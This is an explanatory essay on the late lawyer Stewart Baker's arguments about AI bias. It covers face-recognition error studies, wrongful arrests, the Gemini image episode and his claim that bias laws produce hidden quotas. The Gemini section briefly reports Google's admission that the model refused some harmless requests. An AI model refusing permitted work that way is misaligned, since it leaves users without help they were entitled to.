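# Stewart Baker on AI Regulation and AI Bias

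## Stewart Baker's career, book and podcast

Stewart Baker (1947–2026) was an American national security lawyer who argued in his last years that most claims of AI bias were out of date or had been wrong from the start. He also thought that laws against such bias would do harm, because companies would comply by building racial and gender targets into their algorithms during training, where neither users nor the people being judged could see them. He called these targets "stealth quotas". He was not a general defender of AI, and he took the idea that it might wipe out humanity much more seriously than the idea that it discriminates.

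### Two meanings of algorithmic bias

Both halves of that claim depend on how people build these systems. Instead of writing out the rules, as programmers do for ordinary software, machine learning developers start with a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers, and collect examples for which they already know the right answer. For example, a bank might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its developers feed in an old application, the model produces a guess, and a scoring rule measures how far the guess is from what the borrower did. An automatic procedure then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many rounds the guesses usually become good, and the developers check them against applications they had held back.

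Throughout the process, people choose which old applications to include, what counts as a right answer, and what the scoring rule penalizes. The scoring rule matters most for Baker's argument. A developer can add a second penalty that grows when the model approves one group more often than another. The model's approvals will then be more equal, with some loss of accuracy if necessary, and from the outside it will look like any other model.

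"Algorithmic bias" has two meanings, and much of the dispute comes from people switching between them. In the first sense, a model is biased if it makes more errors for one group. Suppose a bank tests its lending model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the model gets 50 people wrong in the first group and 150 in the second. In the second sense, a model is biased if its outputs favour one group, even if it is equally accurate for both. This would be true if the bank's model got 50 people wrong in each group but approved 700 from the first and 500 from the second, because fewer people in the second group repaid.

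Better examples may cure the unequal errors, and hardly anyone objects to trying. Unequal approvals are harder. If the predictions are right, the bank can equalise the totals only by lending to some people it expects to default, or by refusing some it expects to repay. Whether an accurate but lopsided result deserves the name "bias" at all is a large part of what Baker and his opponents disagreed about. (His opponents have a decent reply: past discrimination may have shaped the repayment records, in which case the model is accurate about an unfair history.)

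### From the Clipper chip to Homeland Security

Baker came to AI regulation and bias after three decades of fights over privacy and surveillance. In 1992 he left the Washington law firm Steptoe & Johnson to become general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The agency was then defending the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would scramble conversations but give the government access to a spare key, so that police with authority for a wiretap could still listen. Bracy, in *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law*, recalls a 1994 Wired article in which Baker set out to debunk seven "myths" about the scheme. He argued that it gave the government no new power to invade privacy and only preserved the wiretaps it could already carry out. Some people wanted unbreakable codes as protection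 against a worse government, but in a passage reproduced on an Elon University page, Baker dismissed as "far-fetched" the idea that guerrillas with encrypted messages would one day bring down a tyrant. By 1996 the Clipper chip was out of use.

In the next episode, which Baker treated as formative, he took the civil-liberties side. After leaving the NSA in 1994, he wrote a long article in favour of "the wall", a set of restrictions that kept intelligence from criminal investigators. In his 2010 memoir, *Skating on Stilts*, Baker says he had thought the dangers to civil liberties "more theoretical than real", but had seen no harm in an extra margin of protection. In August 2001, the FBI learned that two al Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Its criminal investigators begged to join the search, but lawyers told them that nobody could breach the wall. A few weeks later, Baker watched from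 his office window as smoke rose from the Pentagon.

He recanted, testified to the commission investigating the attacks, and in 2005 became the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He spent much of his time there on a dispute with the European Union over airline reservation data, which DHS wanted so that officers could decide, before a plane landed, whom to question. The Europeans had threatened to withhold the data unless DHS kept it from the intelligence agencies and even from other parts of the department. Baker saw this as a return of the wall, now at the insistence of foreigners.

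AFIO's *Stewart Baker* records that he returned to Steptoe in 2009, stayed until 2024, and then set up a solo practice. AFIO is the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, which he had chaired. In early 2026 he was still testifying to the Senate in favour of renewing a surveillance law. He died on 30 April 2026, aged 78, while jogging.

### The argument of *Skating on Stilts*

The title refers to technological progress. Baker wrote that living with tools that improve exponentially is "like skating on stilts that get a little longer each year", since people go faster and have further to fall. The tools that enrich ordinary lives also reach terrorists. His example was air travel, and *A Knowledgeable Insider Warns of the Challenges in Shaping Counterterrorism Policies* (Shenefield, 2010) gives the figures from the book. International airlines flew 28 billion kilometres in 1950 and three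 trillion in 2000. Border officers had about thirty seconds for each arriving passenger, and by 2001 more than a million visitors a month were entering without a visa. Traffic had outgrown the old defences without anyone deciding to drop them.

Better information, early enough, could have made up for the lost time at the border, and Baker objects to privacy law for restricting it. He estimated that if the FBI had been free to search airline reservations, it could have located as many as eleven of the nineteen hijackers. A watch list for expired visas might have yielded a twelfth, and shared addresses and other obvious leads the remaining seven. Baker had the benefit of hindsight, and investigators in August 2001 would have had to pick the same leads out of a great many innocent ones, though the wall did keep them from trying.

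From this he drew a general rule. He wrote that it was "foolish" to restrain government because of "hypothetical civil liberties or privacy abuses", and more foolish still to enforce the restraints as if they mattered more than security. Anyone who wanted a new limit should first show an actual abuse. The rule rests on the idea that a precaution seems harmless when it is written, because its drawbacks are still as hypothetical as the abuse it guards against. The drawbacks appear later, in an emergency that the drafters did not foresee, and by then officials treat the precaution as law.

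Shenefield, a former Justice Department official who admired the book, still found the formula somewhat simplistic, and asked how much risk, how hypothetical an abuse and how speculative a gain Baker had in mind. Abuses of secret surveillance are also hard to demonstrate because the surveillance is secret. Baker's partial answer was to let government have the data, log every use electronically and punish misuse. When officials snooped in Barack Obama's passport file during the 2008 campaign, Baker thought the remedy was to identify and discipline them, and leave the file accessible for legitimate purposes. He had proposed similar ideas to the 9/11 commission in 2003, along with anonymisation and access controls.

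Baker was less generous about his opponents' motives. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis founded the legal right to privacy with an 1890 article against newspaper gossip and snapshots. In *Louis Brandeis* (2010), an excerpt published in The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker calls that right "a reactionary defense of the status quo", both then and now. He thought people complain about each new technology and then get used to it, as they did with photographs, and elsewhere he called privacy "the most adaptable of rights."

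Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security site Lawfare and a friend of Baker's, disputed the framing. In Brookings' *Databuse*, he compared Baker's complaint that privacy groups were blocking even "modest steps" with an article from the same period by the legal writer Jeffrey Rosen on why privacy always loses. Wittes observed that both could be true only if the concept of privacy had become too muddled for anyone to tell who was winning. He proposed dropping the broad idea of privacy for data held by third parties and instead protecting people against harmful uses of it, which is fairly close to Baker's logs and punishments.

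### The exception for biotechnology

The chapter on biotechnology shows that Baker doesn't always oppose acting before harm occurs. In the excerpt that the Hoover Institution published, he tracks how long a stretch of DNA scientists could assemble from scratch. In 2002 a team built the polio virus, which has about 7,500 "base pairs" (the rungs of the DNA ladder), after two years of work. By 2005 others had built an influenza virus of 14,000 base pairs, and by his account a virus of 170,000 followed a year later. Smallpox has roughly 180,000. The price per base pair fell from $10 in 2000 to about 25 cents in 2009. Baker predicted that within ten years any competent biologist with a good laboratory would be able to recreate smallpox, to which most people are no longer immune.

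Companies were already selling made-to-order DNA by mail. A Guardian journalist had ordered a lightly modified piece of the smallpox genome and received it at home. When reporters asked a dozen of these companies whether they screened orders for dangerous sequences, only five said yes.

Baker wanted the government to act before anyone died. He favoured stockpiles of medicine in people's homes and a usable register of researchers who handle dangerous agents. Shenefield reports that Baker thought the most effective measure would be a legal safety standard that biotech companies had to meet to get patent protection. He expected business, privacy and international lobbies to block it until a disaster happened. The publisher's summary of *Skating on Stilts* (Hoover Institution, 2010) lists the defeat of "stronger regulation of biotechnology" among the failures he admitted to.

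That is a heavy-handed form of precaution. It would have bound private companies because of an attack that had never happened, the kind of reason he refused to accept from privacy advocates. Judging from the book, he seems to have treated the cases differently partly because the harm was much larger (millions of deaths, compared with some misuse of records) and partly because he could point to trends in prices and capabilities that were leading towards it. It probably also helped that most of the precautions he liked extended the state's reach, while those he disliked reduced it.

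Baker's argument is weakest on how to decide which future harms are real enough to act on. He partly admitted this in *Smallpox in the garage* (2010), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote that ideology inevitably colours worries about the future, with libertarians fearing what new technology will do for the state, the left fearing what it will do for business, and people like him fearing what it will do for terrorists. His later views on AI follow the same division, since he thought the risk of catastrophe justified early action but the risk of bias did not. But the book doesn't rule out regulating AI companies in advance, so to oppose anti-bias laws he needed to argue separately that the laws themselves did damage, which he did by pointing to the stealth quotas.

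### Podcast, blog and cartoons

Baker made his case on AI largely in informal places. He started the weekly Cyberlaw Podcast in 2013, usually discussing technology news with a panel of lawyers and technologists and sometimes adding a long interview. He described it as "an opinionated roundup", and the speakers often disagreed. In May 2023, Mark MacCarthy, a regular guest, called the existential risks of AI a fantasy, and a debate followed on air. AI had become a frequent topic by then, and Baker's episode notes for *The Cyberlaw Podcast* list a dozen episodes between April 2023 and April 2024 with "AI" in their titles.

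Baker stopped the podcast's news programme at episode 500, in April 2024, but broke the hiatus almost immediately with an interview about a book he had liked. The podcast returned briefly in May 2025 for a conversation with Orin Kerr about the digital Fourth Amendment.

Much of the written record of Baker's views consists of the episode notes for *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, which state a position on each story in a paragraph or less, without developing it. The notes for episode 500, on the podcast's own page, are typical. Baker announced a "rant about political correctness", charged that a bipartisan privacy bill would impose race and gender quotas, and added that he and Adam Hickey, a guest, had debated the bill's language, but he left out what Hickey said against him. Guest hosts also ran some of the episodes, so not everything under the podcast's name is Baker's view. His fuller arguments,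 including his articles on face recognition, are in Lawfare and on the Volokh Conspiracy, a libertarian-leaning group blog written mostly by law professors.

The blog also carried "Cybertoonz", his occasional cartoons about technology policy. Baker, who had written a book with more than a thousand footnotes, presented the new series in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cybertoonz* as a way to discuss policy "without being a bore about it". He had drawn a few underground comics in college but said he still couldn't draw. He reworked a strip by the cartoonist Randall Munroe for one instalment and assembled another from free clip art. The clip-art strip, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cybertoonz 4* of November 2021, grew out of what he called an "endless project" on AI bias and on the biases of the people who kept producing stories and studies about it.

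A cartoon can show an inconsistency quickly. In one from 2024, a speaker asks the Federal Trade Commission, which had promised to protect data about "sensitive locations", whether military bases count, and the answer is no. But cartoons are poorly suited to evaluating a body of research, so the ones about AI bias are best read as statements of attitude.

### How his opponents rated his reasoning

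Lawfare published *Remembering Lawfare Contributing Editor Stewart Baker* (2026), by Antón, Chesney and colleagues, four days after Baker's death. Some generosity is to be expected in tributes from friends, but several of the writers had spent years arguing against him. Wittes recalled that as a young reporter he would bring Baker the arguments of civil libertarians, and Baker would go through them and say where they had merit. He added that Baker's contrarianism "sometimes took him to places he shouldn't have gone". Paul Rosenzweig, a frequent guest on the podcast, granted that Baker occasionally said something outrageous just to watch the reaction, but thought he mostly provoked people to expose a hidden assumption.

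The most useful assessment of Baker comes from Herb Lin, who directed a 1996 National Academies study of American cryptography policy that Baker opposed. Lin often thought Baker's conclusions were wrong but could not find the faulty step. He realised only after the argument that Baker had "set the terms of engagement itself", framing the question so that his conclusion was nearly inevitable, and that he would have had to reject those terms to win.

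The book supports Lin's point. The question of whether a speculative gain in civil liberties is worth American lives has only one answer, so the real dispute is over whether the gain is speculative. With AI, the argument depends in the same way on the definition of "bias". If one accepts Baker's view that a system is biased only when it makes more mistakes about one group than another, then any law that goes further can only be a demand for equal results, and calling it that is close to calling it a quota.

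## Where Baker said AI bias comes from: face recognition and Google Gemini

Critics' best evidence of AI bias, even in Baker's narrow sense of unequal errors, came from face recognition. Baker admitted that this bias had been real, but he thought it was an unintended fault of young technology and that engineers were already fixing it. But two years later, when Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian people in 1940s German uniforms, he said the company had done it on purpose.

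### The 2022 article

Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, began with a 2012 study published by the engineering society IEEE. The best commercial systems of the time correctly matched about 94.5% of photos of men, white people or the middle-aged, compared with 91.7% for the young, 89.5% for women and 88.7% for Black people. The systems therefore failed about twice as often for Black people (11.3%) as for white people (5.5%). Baker thought these results had convinced people that face recognition is racist, and that they kept believing it after the technology improved because nobody expects a few technical tweaks to cure racism.

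Baker named two causes of bias in face recognition. Developers had trained their systems on fewer minority faces, which would explain why algorithms from East Asia did better than Western ones on Asian faces. Photographers also often used lighting and exposure that suited pale skin. More varied training photos would deal with the first problem and better lighting with the second.

As evidence he cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which in 2018 reported "massive gains in accuracy" since 2012 and error rates below 0.2% in good conditions. Baker wrote that ageing and injuries accounted for most of the remaining errors. He also cited the border agency, part of his old department. The agency doesn't record travellers' race, so it used citizenship as a stand-in and found a "negligible" effect on accuracy. Its error rate for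 women fell from 1.7% in a 2017 pilot to 0.2% in 2019, lower than the rate for men. Baker acknowledged that the border is an easy case because the system compares one traveller with one passport photo (a "one-to-one" match). Police usually compare a photo from a crime with a collection of mugshots (a "one-to-many" search) and have little control over the lighting.

He then argued that any remaining gaps were not a moral matter. Many drugs work better in men than in women, and some cause birth defects, but nobody calls the drugs sexist. Doctors adjust the dose, and the dangerous drugs carry warnings or require a prescription. The comparison is a good argument against treating every difference as an insult, but it gives little support for leaving the technology unregulated, because warnings and prescriptions are legal controls, and drug companies must test their products before selling them.

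Baker said that false matches had led to very few arrests. The early studies had found some groups "more difficult to recognize", which means that the systems missed them more often, and a missed match doesn't put anyone in jail. He added that the software reports a match only when it assigns a high probability, often 95%, and that the investigating officer could also look at the two photos to confirm it. At an airport, a traveller the system failed to recognise would only have to answer a few questions.

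Baker contrasted these modest harms with the damage done by the "moral panic". At least five states and several cities had restricted official use of face recognition. IBM had dropped its research, and Microsoft and Amazon had suspended sales to police. Baker said this left the market mainly to Chinese and Russian companies, which took the top six places in a 2019 NIST test of one-to-one matching and still dominated the rankings in December 2021.

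The rankings don't establish that. The three American companies pulled back in 2020, so their retreat can't explain a result from 2019. The test also measures accuracy, not sales. American police did not turn to Chinese suppliers either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists the American company Clearview's system among those that US law enforcement uses most. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that a Florida system open to 263 police departments in 2022 runs on algorithms from Idemia, a French company.

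### The missing false matches

The article's biggest omission is a NIST study published two years earlier. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from mugshots, immigration applications, visa files and border crossings.

A face recognition algorithm turns each photo into a list of numbers and computes a score for how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. A false non-match occurs when two photos of the same person score below the threshold, and a false match occurs when photos of two different people reach it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so the researchers did the same and counted both errors for each group.

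False non-match rates, which Baker's 2012 figures measured, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With the high-quality application photos, most algorithms falsely matched West African, East African and East Asian people far more often than Eastern Europeans. They also made two to five times as many false matches for women as for men. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rate, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates.

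The mugshot results undermine Baker's reassurance about people who are "difficult to recognize". Black faces had the lowest rate of false non-matches in that collection, meaning the algorithms rarely missed a correct match for them. But the algorithms also matched them to the wrong person too often, and that error can get an innocent person arrested.

Better lighting would do little about this. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running summary of its tests, explains that missed matches depend heavily on image quality, while false matches occur even in pristine photos, when an algorithm tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group. This can happen when the algorithm was trained on too few photos of that group. So Baker's first cause, too few training photos, may apply to both kinds of error, but his second, poor lighting, applies mainly to missed matches. Grother and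 colleagues did not investigate causes, but they found that several Chinese algorithms had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, as Baker's explanation about training photos would predict.

Some of the study's findings were favorable to Baker's view. For a few one-to-many algorithms, including those of Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, the researchers found no detectable difference in false matches between groups. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, stressed this result, and NIST noted that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had set off much of the public debate, called the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that the problem was over, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Each reading fits part of the data, since most products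 had a gap but a police department could avoid most of it by buying the right product.

The researchers also complained that critics kept citing studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, which is a different task from recognising someone. Baker was therefore right that people had condemned face recognition on the wrong evidence, although he blamed the 2012 study.

### How a small rate becomes a wrong name

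A false-match rate can look negligible and still matter, because a police search makes so many comparisons. If a system compares one photo separately with every photo in a gallery, then:

expected false matches = number of photos in the gallery × false-match rate

Suppose the gallery holds a million photos, none of them of the culprit, and the false-match rate is one in a million. The search will produce one false match on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If the culprit and the people in the gallery belong to a group with a rate ten times higher, the average is ten, and at least one false match is almost certain. A real gallery is mixed, so the difference would usually be smaller. NIST warns that some one-to-many systems don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

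Police can also run searches with no threshold, in which case Baker's 95% filter doesn't apply. The system then returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the algorithm's false-match rate hardly matter in such a search, because the outcome depends on the person who reviews the list. Even where there is a threshold, a score of 95 doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance that the match is right, since each company defines its own scale.

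### Newer test results

Face recognition has become more accurate since Baker wrote. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the error rate in NIST's test of mugshot searches fell fivefold between 2020 and 2025. As of 30 March 2026, the best system misses about one true match in 500 when it compares two mugshots at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. When it compares a kiosk photo with visa photos, it misses about one in 30. Surveillance footage is harder still, and nobody has a large enough collection of labelled surveillance images to properly measure how accuracy differs between groups.

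The gaps in false matches have not closed. Among the ten best systems in NIST's one-to-one results of March 2025, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times that for men. In the most extreme comparison, the top system falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 attempts, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. That last ratio is uncertain, because there are fewer photos of such narrow groups and wrongly labelled photos can inflate the count of false matches. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation's researchers that in practice the racial gap is closer to a factor of 1.5.

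Biometric Update, a trade publication, says that the top-ranked algorithms now show "very low differentials", but gives no figures. The Federation of American Scientists looked at the 12 companies behind the 20 most accurate systems and tracked the eight that had submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and the American firm Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps by race, sex and age. China's SenseTime had widened all three, and the other four had mixed results.

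Baker described errors due to race and gender as "small and getting smaller", which is true of the number of errors under good conditions. If a system's error rates fall from 2% for men and 4% for women to 1% and 2%, everyone is better off, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. That ratio soon stops mattering for unlocking a phone, but it still matters when a blurred photo is used to search a million mugshots.

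### The IRS op-ed and the trouble with human checking

Soon after the Lawfare article, Baker defended face recognition in the Washington Post. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had planned to use it to confirm taxpayers' identities online. Senator Ron Wyden objected that many such systems are biased, fifteen Republican senators objected on privacy grounds, and the agency dropped the plan. In the excerpts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why you should want the IRS to use facial recognition technology*, Baker called both objections false. He predicted that taxpayers would now wait on the phone for an IRS employee, and said the agency hadn't finished opening its mail from two years before.

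For this purpose his case was fairly strong. The check is one-to-one, the taxpayer cooperates, and anyone the system fails to recognise can try again. He was less convincing in the Lawfare article when he said that false matches at an identity check discriminate against nobody because they only help impostors. False matches also harm the person being impersonated, and if a system confuses women with each other more often than it confuses men, a thief has a somewhat better chance of getting into a woman's account. Other objections had nothing to do with accuracy. Biometric Update's *Moves to limit facial recognition reflect concerns, and maybe misconceptions about bias* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) worried about taxpayers without a webcam or fast internet, and about a private contractor holding so much personal data.

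The op-ed also undermines Baker's own remedy for police errors. In Lawfare, he had proposed that an officer's "own judgment, and eyesight" would catch the machine's mistakes. But when Wyden wanted people to do the verification, Baker replied that people are much worse at it. He wrote that even "super-recognizers", the rare people with exceptional memories for faces, are only about 95% accurate, and gave a figure of 81% for ordinary people, which he called their error rate but evidently meant as their accuracy. He added that humans would almost certainly show more bias, since they have trouble with faces from outside their own ethnic group.

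The Federation of American Scientists quotes his proposal, attributing it to "one commentator", and disputes it on these grounds. Machines tend to fail on hard cases, where humans fail too. In some experiments, combining the algorithm's judgement with a less accurate human one produced worse results than the algorithm alone.

### What officers checked before the wrongful arrests

By March 2026 the federation had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches. The ACLU, which has represented several of the people arrested, counts more. Yu and Wessler name fourteen people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at fifteen in June. Five of these arrests happened before Baker's article appeared, though not all of them were publicly known yet.

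In many of the cases, someone had looked at the match and agreed with it. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler report that detectives confirmed the match only by comparing her photo with the suspect's and deciding the two looked alike, which is almost exactly the check Baker recommended. This check failed because the software finds the most similar faces in a database. If the culprit isn't there, it finds an innocent person who resembles the culprit, and comparing the same two faces again adds very little.

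Line-ups have the same weakness. Police put the lookalike's photo among photos of people who resemble the suspect less, so the witness picks the lookalike. This happened in at least seven of the cases. In New York, where police rules treat a match only as a lead, a victim picked out Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man she had described.

Officers often failed to look for evidence that didn't depend on the face. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests. Police had not checked alibis in six of them and had not collected key evidence in five. Baker's broader suggestion was to get "additional confirmation" before anyone relies on a match. This would have prevented many of these arrests if it had meant calling an employer or checking where the suspect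 was that day. Detroit now bars its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar law.

Baker thought such rules were "stunningly easy" to build, but getting police to follow them has proved much harder. The Post found that fifteen departments in twelve states had arrested people on a match without other evidence, against their own standards. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective who had him jailed over a forged cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy against treating a match as an identification.

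Baker was right that the known cases are few. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it. However, the number of mistakes is unknown, because most departments don't have to report their searches and prosecutors often don't have to tell defendants about them. The known cases also don't show how much harm comes from the algorithms' unequal error rates. Seven of the eight people in the Post's investigation were Black, but Black people are also overrepresented in mugshot databases, and several of the more recent victims are white.

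### Gemini and the German soldiers

The Gemini affair of February 2024 involved the other meaning of bias, which is about who appears in a system's output. Image generators learn from pictures on the internet, and if most of the pictures labelled "doctor" show white men, a request for a doctor will mostly produce white men. A developer can counteract this by changing the training or by adding words to the user's request before the image model receives it. Baker said Google had added words, "sneakily editing" requests so that a user who wanted America's founding fathers got, for example, "indigenous" ones. The same editing produces a Black or Asian soldier when a user asks for a German soldier of 1943.

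Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

In *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, his notes for a podcast episode, Baker (2024) rejected the word "error" and called the images "entirely deliberate efforts" to give users what Google thought they should want. His account is closer to Google's than it sounds. Google admitted that it had wanted diversity, and Baker attributed the "bizarre results" to hubris and incompetence, which makes sense only if Google had not wanted those results. Google therefore chose the policy deliberately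 but did not intend the images of soldiers it produced. The policy is easier to defend when a request leaves the person's appearance open, as one for a doctor does, than when the picture can be historically wrong, as with the soldiers.

Baker also described the images as "diversity quotas", the charge he was already making against AI bias laws. Gemini was a useful example for him because anyone could see what had happened. His guests, Mark MacCarthy and the technology lawyer Jim Dempsey, asked whether anyone can trust AI developers who say their guardrails make their systems safe if Google could lose control of something like this. They doubted developers' competence, whereas Baker mainly objected to companies overriding their customers. He extended the complaint to experts who wanted AI models to refuse requests for harmful deepfakes. In the version of the notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's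 *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, Baker adds that people learned to hate the tech companies in the 2010s and that the companies have now "learned to hate us".

In July 2025 the Trump administration turned a similar complaint into purchasing policy with an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires any large language model the government buys to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that the order was probably constitutional and that its principles were reasonable, though imperfectly expressed.

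## Baker's argument that AI bias laws produce hidden quotas

Baker worried more about algorithms that pick employees, borrowers and students than about Gemini's pictures, because a similar adjustment to those algorithms would be much harder to spot. He expected bias laws to make such adjustments routine. The laws he attacked borrowed the disparate impact test from employment law, and he thought that test had already pushed employers towards quotas.

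### Disparate impact before AI

Someone who sues an employer for discrimination usually has to show that it treated her worse because of her race or sex. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court allowed another kind of claim. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Black applicants met these requirements much less often, and the company couldn't show that the requirements had much to do with the work. The Court ruled them unlawful whether or not the company had meant to discriminate.

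Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. The plaintiff first shows that a practice falls disproportionately on one group. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity by proving that it relates to the job. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity.

Baker thought that the business necessity defence was nearly worthless in practice and that sensible employers therefore just hired a balanced workforce. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions* (2024), he quoted the Supreme Court's warning in Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989) that disparate-impact liability can leave an employer "little choice" but to adopt a quota system. The Court was rejecting a crude comparison between a cannery's unskilled and skilled workers, so its warning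 was partly about judges comparing the wrong groups.

His better example was Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates did well and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The firefighters who had passed sued and won. Justice Scalia foresaw a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", the constitutional rule against unequal treatment by government. Fear of liability had led the city to act on race, as Baker said employers would, although the courts then stopped it.

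### The argument of "Stealth Quotas"

Baker applied this argument to AI in October 2022 in *Stealth Quotas*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. He argued that a bias law treats a statistical disparity as a harm that somebody must fix. Developers can't remove only the illegitimate reasons for the disparity from a trained model, so they constrain its results instead, which makes the model less accurate. Because the vendor does this before the sale, people rejected by the algorithm never learn why.

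Baker imagined an Ivy League college that trains a model on ten years of applications and the grades those students later earned. He expected the model to choose disproportionately many Asian students. If the law then made the developer retrain the model for racial balance, it would still find the best students within each group, but some applicants would lose places because of their race. Baker called the result "the most scientific of quota systems". In his terms, the college would have replaced individual fairness, which judges each person without regard to group, with group fairness, which equalises results between groups.

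### How much balance the law demands

Baker described disparate impact as any outcome in which benefits don't reach a group in proportion to its share of society. The legal test is looser. Under a 1978 federal guideline, a group's selection rate is evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for 100 jobs, and a model picks 72 from A and 28 from B. The selection rates are 12% and 7%, so group B's rate is about 58% of group A's, which is below the threshold.

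| Picked from A | Picked from B | Rate for A | Rate for B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 28 | 12% | 7% | 58% |
| 65 | 35 | 10.8% | 8.8% | 81% |
| 60 | 40 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The model fails the guideline. An employer could satisfy it by moving seven places, while equal rates would require moving twelve. The employer could also keep the original result by proving that the model measures ability to do the job. The comparison is with the applicants, not with society at large.

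The looser test also weakens a challenge that Baker liked to cite, because a job qualification can pass the guideline despite a small disparity. The law professor Gail Heriot had offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and nobody had collected.

A weaker form of Baker's objection holds. If the employer reaches 65 and 35 by preferring people from group B, seven people from group A still lose a job because of their group. A nervous company might also go to 60 and 40 to be safe. Baker supported this claim about company behavior with court opinions and his own sense of corporate incentives, but gave no figures on how often it happens.

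In a 2021 debate recorded in The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Bias*, Baker said it would be hard to call an AI hiring tool unrelated to the job, because its developers train it on people who have succeeded in that job. If so, an accurate model should have a better business necessity defence than most old-fashioned tests. This weakens his hidden-quota argument, which is therefore strongest against laws that leave the defence out.

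### Whether anyone can take a model apart

Baker's opponent in that debate was Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at Berkeley. Weaver described a model that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs in photos until it turned out to be relying on the snow and trees in the background. He feared that models judging people would rely on similarly irrelevant details, or on substitutes for race. Even if a developer removes race from the data, a model can largely reconstruct it from names and postcodes.

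Weaver wanted regulation that forced companies to explain decisions about people and let others examine their training data. Baker was wary of a general ban on substitutes for race or sex. He said that lenders may not refuse a whole neighbourhood because it is Black, but that almost everything correlates with race or sex to some extent. He argued that a law against using anything that correlates would therefore impose quotas on every decision.

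Baker changed his position on whether AI's decisions can be explained. When Weaver said that AI "can't show its work", Baker replied that developers could vary the inputs, see how the output changed, and get a fairly good idea of which factors mattered. But in 2022 he wrote that the reasons for an algorithm's success "cannot really be explained or understood", and concluded that only quotas could remove a disparity. If his earlier view was right, a developer may be able to find the factor behind a disparity, the equivalent of the snow, and remove it without setting a target for the results.

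They also argued about a program that predicted which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. Baker answered that its predictions were about equally reliable for both races, and that nobody can equalise both reliability and the rate of wrongful marking when the races reoffend at different rates.

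The arithmetic supports him. Take two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 20 will reoffend:

- In the first group, the program flags 50 people and is right about 40 of them. It has wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 20%.
- In the second group, it flags 20 people and is right about 16. It has wrongly flagged 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend, or 5%.

In both groups, 80% of flagged people reoffend and the program flags 80% of reoffenders, but someone who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. So even the narrow definition of bias as unequal errors doesn't determine whether the program is biased, because someone has to decide which errors to count.

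Weaver replied that the program performed poorly. It had rated some white defendants with long records as safer than Black defendants with short ones, and a much simpler model based on past convictions did better. Baker agreed, and added that with age included "you don't need the AI at all". The same arithmetic would still apply to a better model, but the county did not have to choose between accuracy and fairness when it bought a program that performed worse than a short checklist.

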